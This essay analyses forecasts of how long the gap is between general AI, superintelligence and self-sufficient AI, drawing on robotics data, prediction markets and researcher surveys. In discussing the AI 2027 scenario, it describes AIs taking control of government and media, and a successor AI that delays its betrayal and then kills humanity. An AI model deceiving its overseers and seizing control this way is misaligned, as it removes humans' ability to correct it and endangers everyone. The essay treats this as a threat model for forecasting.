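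Alexander has doubts about this part of the scenario. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he describes Willow Run, a factory that was making a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford to build it. He accepts three years as a sensible comparison but doubts that superintelligence would cut the time from three years under 1940s officials to one, although he says he can object only "based on vague heuristics".

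Data from Epoch AI support his doubt. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a shock forced factories to expand suddenly. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. In the cases they consider most comparable, shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They also find that American car plants need six to ten months for a full refit. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying and converting car factories in February 2028 and expects total production of all kinds of robots to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. That leaves about four months, less than the quickest refit in the Epoch AI data.

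Better planning could remove delays caused by disorganization, such as missing parts or workers who do not know the next step. It is much less clear that planning could speed up installing and testing precision machines, so a fivefold speedup seems optimistic for the first wave of factories. Later waves might go faster because robots could help build them.

Others expect an even faster buildup. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he expects superintelligent systems to build a robot economy in months once their inability to act in the physical world holds them back. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, while Todd's scenario takes up to five years to reach that output.

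### The industrial explosion

Some forecasters expect an "industrial explosion", in which production keeps accelerating after the first robots arrive because robots build the factories that build more robots. *AI 2027* broadly agrees with the account of it by Forethought, a research organisation, and gives its own estimate of the speed. The world economy doubles in about twenty years. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so *AI 2027* suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year. Because plants and insects can double in weeks, and some algae in hours, it suggests that more advanced machines might eventually double as quickly.

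The car factory comparison is incomplete because a factory that makes its own weight in cars has not made another factory, and the steelworks, mines, power stations and several layers of suppliers it relies on would also have to double. A one-year doubling time is therefore better evidence of what physics allows than of what would happen soon after superintelligence. The writers concede that the early robot economy would grow partly by trading with the human economy and using up its old equipment.

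The number of robots may not be the main obstacle to self-sufficiency. Suppose AI systems depend on 30 million workers, a figure within Cotra's guess of tens of millions. A robot that worked around the clock would work about as many hours as four people on 40-hour weeks, so roughly seven million robots could cover the work. Factories could make them in about nine to seventeen months at the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030.

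That calculation assumes that a robot does as much in an hour as a person, never breaks down, and can be wherever the work is. Lee expects a long wait because he doubts those assumptions. In his debate with Cotra, he compares humanoids with the delivery robots he saw at a university six years earlier, which worked well but still have not spread everywhere. He also argues that robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and that a mine in Chile could not rely on a machine whose elbow motor wears out in a week. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because that would be cheaper than a robot that could do everything.

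Cotra thinks that poor control software limits today's robots more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful and shorten the wait considerably. Denain and Rivière offer some support for her view by reporting that a robotics company has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Cotra also suggests that superintelligent AI might skip humanoids by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

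### Moving the end point in one forecast

The race ending of *AI 2027* gives a date for something close to each of the four end points. The intervals below start from its superhuman coder in March 2027.

| End point | Nearest event in the story | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to exceed top experts in other fields | November 2027 | 8 months |
| Superintelligence | The story's own milestone | December 2027 | 9 months |
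| Control through people and computers | The last month of plausible human control | December 2027 | 9 months |
| Self-sufficient AI | Agent-5's successor kills humanity and goes on expanding | Mid-2030 | 3 years 3 months |

The choice of end point alone makes the interval about four times longer, since the capabilities and events are the same. The date for self-sufficiency is also the latest possible. In *AI 2027*, only a few niche human industries still trade with the robot economy by late 2029, and the successor AI delays its betrayal because waiting makes success more certain. The successor could probably have managed without people some months before it killed them.

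The end point matters even more for forecasters who expect slow progress in robotics. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years and could come much sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Yet Cotra recalls a post in which he said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. That is weaker than a forecast, but it suggests that they disagree much less about AI's future mental abilities than about what it will be able to build. Someone with Lee's views could expect an interval of about a decade if a catastrophe needs only mental skill, and half a century if it also needs robots.

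In *AI 2027*, extinction comes about two and a half years after humans lose control, and they cannot correct anything in that time because the AIs already control the government and the media. Lee's extra decades would be far more valuable, provided that nobody handed control to an AI that still needed human labor.

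## Forecasting platforms, and why a gap is not the difference of two medians

Cotra and Lee each choose an end point and argue for a date, whereas on a forecasting platform the question writer fixes both ends of the gap before anyone answers. The combined answers are the closest thing to a public estimate of the interval, but they seem to contradict one another. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected superintelligence a little under three years after weak AGI. But the site's median date for the first "general AI system", which sounds like an easier target than superintelligence, was more than five and a half years after its median date for weak AGI.

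Much of this conflict comes from subtracting one median from another, which does not necessarily give the median gap. The rest comes from differences in what the questions require and who answers them.

### Direct answers about the gap

Metaculus has had a question by casens on the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence open since the end of 2021. In November 2024, the median answer from 283 forecasters was 42.2 months. The median fell to 29.9 months by July 2025, rose to 32.8 by the end of October 2025, and had dropped to 28.1 by late October 2026.

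The middle half of that distribution runs from under nine months to almost ten years. Outside that range, forecasters on the casens question in July 2025 put 12% on a gap of more than 50 years and about 1% on a gap of less than a day. An answer of "about two and a half years" therefore omits the substantial probability of a gap of months and of a gap of decades.

In 2020 the user Matthew Barnett wrote a similar question about the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. In December 2024 Metaculus showed a median of 19.7 months from 231 forecasters, with a 16% chance of more than 30 years. In October 2025 the median was 22.4 months, with the middle half of the distribution running from 5 to 159 months, and in November it was 21.2 months. The shorter wait makes sense because an oracle does not need to carry out long projects by itself.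 An oracle could still complete the full combination if people did whatever it recommended.

Both questions measure time from the arrival of weak AGI, so the tests for weak AGI matter. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes them as tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The system must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture without explicit training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do both and be able to explain how it works.

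No company has much reason to run these tests. In the comments on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user guesses that every current language model saw SAT questions during training, and says nobody will bother to remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. If that is right, the official date of weak AGI could come long after systems have the abilities the question was meant to capture, which would shorten the recorded gap without any change in the AI itself.

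The October 2026 reading shows a sign of this problem. A quarter of the probability for weak AGI lay before 23 September 2026, more than a month before the reading, though the question was still open. Some forecasters may have left old answers in place. Others may have thought that an existing system already qualified and that the site would eventually resolve the question that way.

### The months between two median dates

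Metaculus has separate questions for the arrival dates of the two kinds of general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked for the date of weak AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets harder tests for a single system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces several of them:

- The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and with people, and try to unmask the machine.
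- Given suitable robotic hardware and readable instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from many subjects.

A reader can estimate the gap between weak and general AI by subtracting one median date from the other. The table compares the result with answers to the direct question about superintelligence.

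| Reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Months between the medians | Direct answer: weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 40 | 42.2 months (November 2024) |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 months |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 months |

In two of the three rows, the gap from weak AGI to general AI, calculated by subtraction, is longer than the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence. The size of this conflict also changes quickly. In June 2026 Metaculus forecast weak AGI for June 2028 and general AI for February 2033, 56 months apart. Four months later the difference was 38 months, because forecasters had moved their date for general AI more than two years earlier and their date for weak AGI less than one year earlier.

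The conflict was once much larger. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one contributor noted that Metaculus put about eleven years between weak AGI and general AI, but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence, and asked what they were missing. Another replied that the forecasts were inconsistent and remained so even though people had pointed this out at least twice before.

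### Why medians do not subtract

An event is equally likely to happen before or after its median date. The average gap between two events always equals the average date of the later event minus the average date of the earlier one, but the median gap need not equal the difference between their median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely.

| Future | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
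|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| Median of the column | 2028 | 2035 | 1 year |

The median dates are seven years apart, but the median gap is one year. These figures are consistent because the median date for weak AGI comes from future B, while the median date for superintelligence comes from future C. The average gap does equal the difference between the average dates, and both are four years and eight months.

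The same thing can happen on a large scale with the Metaculus forecasts, because both the date of weak AGI and the length of the gap have long right tails. At the end of October 2025, forecasters put weak AGI at a median of October 2027, with the middle half of the distribution running from April 2026 to May 2031. The median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 32.8 months, with the middle half running from 9.5 to 135 months. Adding the two medians gives superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the median date for general AI.

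A rough calculation gives a very different answer. It assumes that each forecast follows a log-normal curve (which has a long right tail) fitted to the published median and quartiles, and that the date of weak AGI is independent of the length of the gap that follows. The median date for superintelligence then falls in the second half of 2033, because either a late weak AGI or a long gap is enough to make superintelligence late. That is shortly after the median date for general AI, roughly as expected for a harder milestone. The same calculation with the October 2026 figures puts superintelligence in about 2032, more than a year after general AI, so under these assumptions the contradiction disappears in both cases.

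The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If the gap were always short after an early weak AGI and long after a late one, the medians would add up, and superintelligence would have a median date of July 2030. Forecasters who expect fast AI progress to bring both milestones forward lean towards this case. For them, a median date of June 2033 for general AI would be a real inconsistency that statistics could not explain. The answer for the crowd as a whole probably lies between the two calculations, but the platform publishes each forecast separately and does not show how individuals connect them.

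### Robots, crowds and rewards

The questions also measure different things. Superintelligence requires only mental skill, but the general AI question also requires a system to assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects robotics to lag could consistently put superintelligence before the first "general AI system". The general AI question's date also depends on someone building the right hardware and publicly demonstrating the result with one unified system, which a laboratory that already had a superintelligence might not prioritize.

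Some people think the same question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders put a 76% chance on it not being general enough. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, could still pass. The market had only a handful of traders and depends on one person's judgement, but the criticism is compatible with the point about robots. A list of tests can require a physical skill that a dangerous system does not need and still omit the ability to learn, which such a system probably needs.

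The people who answer the two kinds of question are also different. By October 2026 about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, more than five times as many as had forecast the gap. Those who choose to think about superintelligence may expect it sooner than the average user of the site. The combined forecasts don't show how much this matters. A platform could find out by comparing the dates that gap forecasters gave for weak AGI and general AI with the dates everyone else gave.

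Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on these questions, because Metaculus scores a forecast only after its question resolves. The question by casens closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200, while Metaculus lists 2300 for the oracle question. Either could resolve earlier, but only after someone had built a superintelligence, when forecasters might no longer care about their scores. Metaculus's spot score counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment. For the gap question that moment was 31 December 2021, the day after it opened, so nobody who joined later can earn that score.

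The incentive to forecast honestly is weakest for extinction, the end point that matters most. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive the points, so a forecaster who cares about points should give a low number whatever they believe. The 1% might still reflect what forecasters believe, but the scoring system gives little help in determining whether it does.

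Other questions on the site bear on whether superintelligence would quickly change the physical world. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year. At that rate the economy would double in about ten years, far more slowly than the robot economy in *AI 2027*. Only 35 people answered, but their forecasts are consistent with powerful AI existing for years before robots and factories catch up.

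Metaculus forecasters also doubt that people would respond well to a warning. One question in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* collection supposes that AI kills more than a million people before 2050 and asks whether the policy response will be insufficient. In 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that it would be. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the answer depends on what counts as "insufficient", but it suggests that forecasters do not assume people would use a long interval well.

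### Betting on the gap at Manifold

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and the market price works as a probability. If a share that pays out when an event happens costs 42% of its full payout, the implied probability is 42%. Traders can profit by correcting prices they think are wrong, which should help keep different markets consistent. With play money and few traders, this correction often does not happen.

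Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast take-off as superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, followed by major social, political or environmental disruption within the same six months. Examples of disruption include fusion power, major medical advances and mass layoffs. In March 2025 the market gave a 42% chance of this happening before 2030 and a 76% chance of it happening after 2030 or never. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should not total more than 100%, but they total 118%.

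The 42% also conflicts with the price of a market on superintelligence. A fast take-off before 2030 requires superintelligence before 2030, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. But in April 2025 traders gave superintelligence before 2030 only an 18% chance, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which lists prices for a series of yearly markets. The fast take-off price is easier to distrust, because that market had only about 1,000 units of play money in it, while the market on superintelligence before 2031 had about 14,000.

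In Manifold's yearly series, the median dates for AGI and superintelligence are about five years apart. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025 Manifold gave AGI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. In April the site gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving before 2033. Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so it does not require robots. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029*, one user finds the five-year gap too large, because AGI could automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a year. Another thinks the gap could plausibly be anywhere from less than a year to about five years, and that shortages of data, computing power or energy would cause the longer gaps. Both users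 treat the five years as the market's median gap, but that does not follow from the prices.

The prices can still give an estimate of the average gap between AGI and superintelligence. In April 2025 traders gave AGI a 64% chance of arriving before 2032 and superintelligence a 40% chance. If every superintelligence also counts as an AGI, the difference of 24 percentage points is the probability that the world has AGI but not superintelligence when 2032 begins. The difference is 19 points for the start of 2033, 18 for 2034 and 14 for 2035. Adding up the differences for every year gives an estimate of the average gap, because each one is the expected share of a year that the world spends between the two milestones. This method cannot recover the median gap. It also fails if there is a real chance that superintelligence never arrives, because the differences then never fall to zero and their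 sum keeps growing.

The prices also contain small errors. The same list gave AGI an 82% chance of arriving before 2041 and an 81% chance of arriving before 2042, although any AGI that arrives before 2041 also arrives before 2042. A one-point error is harmless for judging whether AGI is likely this century, but it matters more in a calculation that depends on many small differences between prices.

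Another Manifold market avoids the problem of definitions by asking about opinion. The site's users vote every month on whether "artificial general intelligence", which is left undefined, exists, and later on whether superintelligence exists. The market resolves to "yes" if a majority votes that superintelligence exists within six months of the first majority for AGI. Unlike the Metaculus questions, this one could resolve without anyone running a test. The result would show how fast Manifold users changed their minds about the two terms, which might be much faster or slower than AI's capabilities change. When the market opened, a third of voters already believed that a weak form of AGI existed, and the trend suggested a majority by February 2025.

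### How forecasts of AI have fared

No platform has been able to test its forecasts of the gap, because neither milestone has officially arrived. Forecasts of the dates of weak AGI and general AI have a longer record, which is not reassuring. According to The Decoder, the median for weak AGI was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that it was January 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open. The Metaculus median was December 2026 in January 2025 and had slipped to September 2027 by October 2026.

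New evidence should change forecasts, so a median can move without anyone having made a mistake. But a move of more than twenty years, nearly all in one direction, suggests that the early forecasts badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The later slippage suggests that forecasters overcorrected, or that they underestimated how long the formal tests would take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar change in Metaculus' AGI forecasts, from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2025. It adds that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, so the date on which AI meets them would be weak evidence of when it could do what most people mean by AGI.

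The forecast of the gap has moved less than the forecasts of the dates, but forecasters have also had less new information about the gap. They can learn a lot from better models about when weak AGI might arrive, but much less about what happens afterwards, since nobody has seen a system pass that point.

Metaculus users have sometimes been overconfident when forecasting AI. In an early group of 16 resolved numerical AI questions, only two answers fell inside the middle half of the crowd's distribution, though about eight should have. The rest were split between faster and slower progress than expected. In a group of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the crowd expected about 17 to come true and 11 did. These questions mostly covered periods of less than a year, and one surprise can affect several of them at once, so they are limited evidence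 about gaps that might last decades. Still, they are a reason to treat the middle half of the gap forecast as too narrow.

In the forum discussion where someone noticed the inconsistency, contributors also argued about whether such forecasts are worth anything. One said that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no similar past events from which to estimate a base rate, and doubted that any forecast of AGI contained more signal than noise. Another replied that careful reasoning had already proved useful. In late 2018 and early 2019, some people he knew were discussing whether training a model to predict text could lead to general intelligence, long before most of the world took that idea seriously.

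The reply shows that some individuals saw the direction of AI early, but it does less to defend the platforms. A crowd's median can miss what a well-informed minority knows, and that minority is hard to identify in advance. The sceptic's comparison with pure noise also seems too strong, because platform forecasts change with the evidence and are at least explicit enough for someone to find their inconsistencies.

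### Five capabilities with the same expected date

The interval involves more than two capabilities, and subtracting their medians can give a badly wrong estimate of its length. Suppose that coding, cyber offence, persuasion, research automation and robotics all have a median arrival date of 2032. The difference between any two medians is zero, but it would be very surprising if all five arrived on the same day.

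The expected interval depends on the standard deviation of each date, *s*, and the correlation between the dates, *r*. The standard deviation measures how uncertain each date is. If a date follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the capability arrives within *s* years of the average. The correlation measures how closely the dates move together. At *r* = 0, one capability's early arrival gives no information about when the others will arrive, while at *r* = 1 they all arrive early or late by the same amount.

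The arrival date of each capability is then the sum of three parts:

- The average date, which is 2032 for all five.
- A shared shift that moves every capability together, such as faster or slower growth in computing power. Its standard deviation is *s* × √*r*.
- A separate shift for that capability alone, such as an unexpected difficulty with robot hands. Its standard deviation is *s* × √(1 − *r*).

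The interval is the latest date minus the earliest. The average date and the shared shift are the same for both, so they cancel, and only the separate shifts remain. When five numbers come independently from the same bell curve, the largest and smallest are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart. The result is:

Expected interval = 2.33 × *s* × √(1 − *r*)

With *s* set at five years, the correlation makes the difference between an interval of a decade and one of about a year.

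| Correlation between arrival dates | Expected interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 years |
| 0.5 | 8.2 years |
| 0.9 | 3.7 years |
| 0.99 | 1.2 years |

With no correlation, the first capability would arrive on average in early 2026 and the last in late 2037, even though the median for each is 2032. At a correlation of 0.9, there is about a one in twenty chance that the interval between the first and the last exceeds six years.

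The formula also shows that a forecaster can have almost no idea when dangerous AI will arrive and still be fairly confident that its capabilities will arrive close together. Suppose a forecaster doubles *s* to ten years because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but raises the correlation to 0.975 because the same breakthroughs would bring all five capabilities. The expected interval is still 3.7 years.

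The expected interval also depends on the number of capabilities, since each one added to the full combination is another chance for something to arrive late. If a catastrophe needed only two of them, the factor of 2.33 would fall to 1.13, and the expected interval with uncorrelated dates would fall from 11.6 years to 5.6.

Real forecasts violate this model's assumptions in ways that can easily matter more than the correlation. Most obviously, the average dates differ. Suppose that the correlation is 0.9 and *s* is five years, as before, but robotics has an average date ten years after the other four. The expected interval rises from 3.7 years to about 11.6, the same as for five uncorrelated capabilities with a common average. When one capability is far behind, as Lee expects robotics to be, the interval depends mostly on how far behind it is.

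Bell curves are also the wrong shape for many of these forecasts. They are symmetrical, while the Metaculus distributions have long right tails, and they give no probability to a capability never arriving. If a forecaster gives robotics a 10% chance of never reaching the required level, their average interval is infinite. Their median interval is still finite, which is a good reason for platforms to report medians, as long as readers do not subtract one median from another to get the interval.

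The model also fixes all five dates in advance, so the arrival of one capability cannot change the arrival of another. In reality, early arrivals will probably affect later ones. Automated research could speed up all the remaining work, and if the first arrival doubled the pace of progress on the other four, it would halve the expected interval at any correlation. But a severe cyberattack by an AI system might lead governments to restrict training or computing power, which would delay the remaining capabilities.

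## Expert surveys and individual estimates

Surveys reach the people who build AI, and their organisers usually publish who answered and how they worded the questions. Most survey questions are about dates, and subtracting one median date from another does not reliably give the median interval, for the same reason as on Metaculus. Questions about what will happen in the years after human-level AI avoid this problem because they are about the interval itself. The problem also disappears if the interval began with the hacking results of 2026, because the start date is then known and can be subtracted from the median end date to give the median length.

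### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in October 2023, it contacted people who had published at six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

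Every survey round since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) has found a gap between the forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and at every job. A consistent forecaster would give similar dates, since a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Its dates below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

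| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why forecasts for the task and occupation questions differ, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, participants estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job could easily make full automation seem further away. Some participants may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines,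 although they were asked only when the machines would be possible.

Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The 69 years would then partly be a forecast of how far robots will lag behind software. The jobs people named as the last to be automated do not fit this explanation well. They most often named computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). If they had mainly been thinking of the limits of robots, they should have named manual trades more often.

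The statistical method also contributes to the late date. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Half of the participants gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers about occupations went no further than 2073. Their probabilities for later years, including 2116, came entirely from the shape of the fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

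The format of the question also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked in how many years machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task, the answer was 17 years. When they kept the same definition but asked how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted answer was 34 years. The 17-year difference is longer than the interval many forecasters predict.

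### Dates for single skills

The same survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, and about 250 people answered for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The table gives the tasks closest to the five capabilities. The date for the novel-writing task comes from The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, and the others come from Grace and colleagues.

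| Capability | Nearest task | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Build a website that handles payments, from specifications alone | 2028 |
| Cyber offence | Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 at the latest |
| Persuasion | Write a novel that becomes a bestseller | About 2030 |
| Research automation | Improve an existing language model by further training | 2028 |
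| Research automation | Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Research automation | Carry out a new study and write a publishable paper | 2042 |
| Robotics | Fold laundry | 2033 at the latest |
| Robotics | Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 |

The matches are loose, especially for persuasion, since writing a novel does not require changing anyone's mind about a particular claim. The task for cyber offence combines finding a flaw with repairing it, which is the defender's job. Still, the dates put about fourteen years between competent coding and original research, and house wiring comes before the research paper. *AI 2027* has a very different order, with automated research coming years before most robots.

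Different people answered about each task, so no respondent estimated the fourteen-year gap. Respondents also seem to hold the distant dates much less firmly than the near ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart, the dates for single tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for machines beating humans at every task moved earlier by thirteen, so the gap shrank by about twelve years.

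Some of the nearest forecast dates already look too late. The AI systems that Redwood Research described in early 2026 did months of useful work on large software projects, so they could probably have built a payment website. Later that year, OpenAI's Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, which is the harder half of the security task.

Models can also gain a skill suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a jump in models' ability to add large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. If a dangerous skill appeared this way, even a good forecast of overall progress could be wrong by years about when it would appear.

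### What researchers expect after human-level AI

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts also asked participants to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Participants then gave probabilities for what would happen two years and thirty years later.

| Development after machines beat humans at every task | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Responses |
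|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times faster | 20% | 80% | 298 |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% | 282 |

These are median answers, so the typical researcher thinks vastly superhuman machines will probably take more than two years after human-level AI but less than thirty. A log-normal curve through the two probabilities gives a median wait of about 19 years, and a straight line between them gives about 24. For the tenfold speedup, the same two methods give about 8 and 16 years. The much shorter wait for the speedup is odd, since machines that made all technology improve ten times faster would presumably improve quickly themselves. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the difference.

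Metaculus users expect a much shorter interval, 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Their interval also starts earlier, because a machine that beat humans at every task could pass the tests for weak AGI. The researchers' interval is many times longer, even though its later start should make it shorter. The end points differ too, as "all professions" includes surgeons and electricians, whose work requires robots. The need for robots probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the researchers' starting point already includes machines that can do every physical task.

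The researchers also considered the main argument for expecting a short interval, which is that AI systems doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 participants, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely.

Researchers' estimates of the interval between human-level and vastly superhuman AI have barely changed since 2016. The median chance that the interval would be two years or less was 10% in all three surveys, and the chance that it would be thirty years or less rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same seven years, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. Keeping the interval estimates nearly constant is reasonable if progress before human-level AI is little evidence about progress afterwards, but it could also mean that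 few respondents had thought much about the interval.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest results on general AI, from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

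The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If this happened, the expert's median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. Both sets of dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the median expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057.

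These are also predictions about what a panel of experts will say, which might lag behind what AI can do. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had confused the two. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the report had presented this as the scenario's probability.

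The panel did not forecast when superintelligence would arrive, so its answers cannot show how long after AGI the full combination would arrive. It did forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. Each increase is a little over one doubling, so the experts expected the first to take about eight months and the second at least three years.

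A sharp slowdown could produce that pattern, but the first forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2024, they would pass eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters' median date for that was 2028, and the public's was 2037. The panel's AGI date may be too late for the same reason as the experts' time-horizon forecast, though a system can do long software tasks and still be far from replacing every professional.

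The institute's 2022 tournament included more questions about what follows AGI. In a write-up with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI that passes several tests of mental ability was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts who answered that question.

After the tournament, participants also estimated the probability of two events by 2070. One was AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much as that would. The other was "transformative AI", which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

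| Group | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
| Experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |

If such growth requires AGI, the last column is roughly the chance that the economy has reached that growth rate by 2070, given that AGI has arrived by then. Superforecasters thought growth would usually stay below that rate after AGI, at least for a while, whereas experts thought it would usually exceed it. Neither estimate gives the length of time between AGI and such growth, because AGI might arrive in 2035 or in 2069.

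Even this limited inference is shaky. When the question mentioned only the growth rate, the same experts gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 15% by 2100. That is lower than their 16% chance by 2070, though it covers thirty more years. The label "transformative AI" seems to have made them more confident in the same event. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

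### Individuals who link two dates

An individual forecaster can describe how two events are related, which a survey median cannot show. Scott Alexander does this in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then gives the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of all knowledge work, a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten.

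Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Alexander starts from that figure and shortens it, because early AI has spread faster than computers by nearly every measure, including company revenue. A superintelligent AI might make the gap very short by organising its own adoption. Regulation might make it long if AI was not clever enough to get around it.

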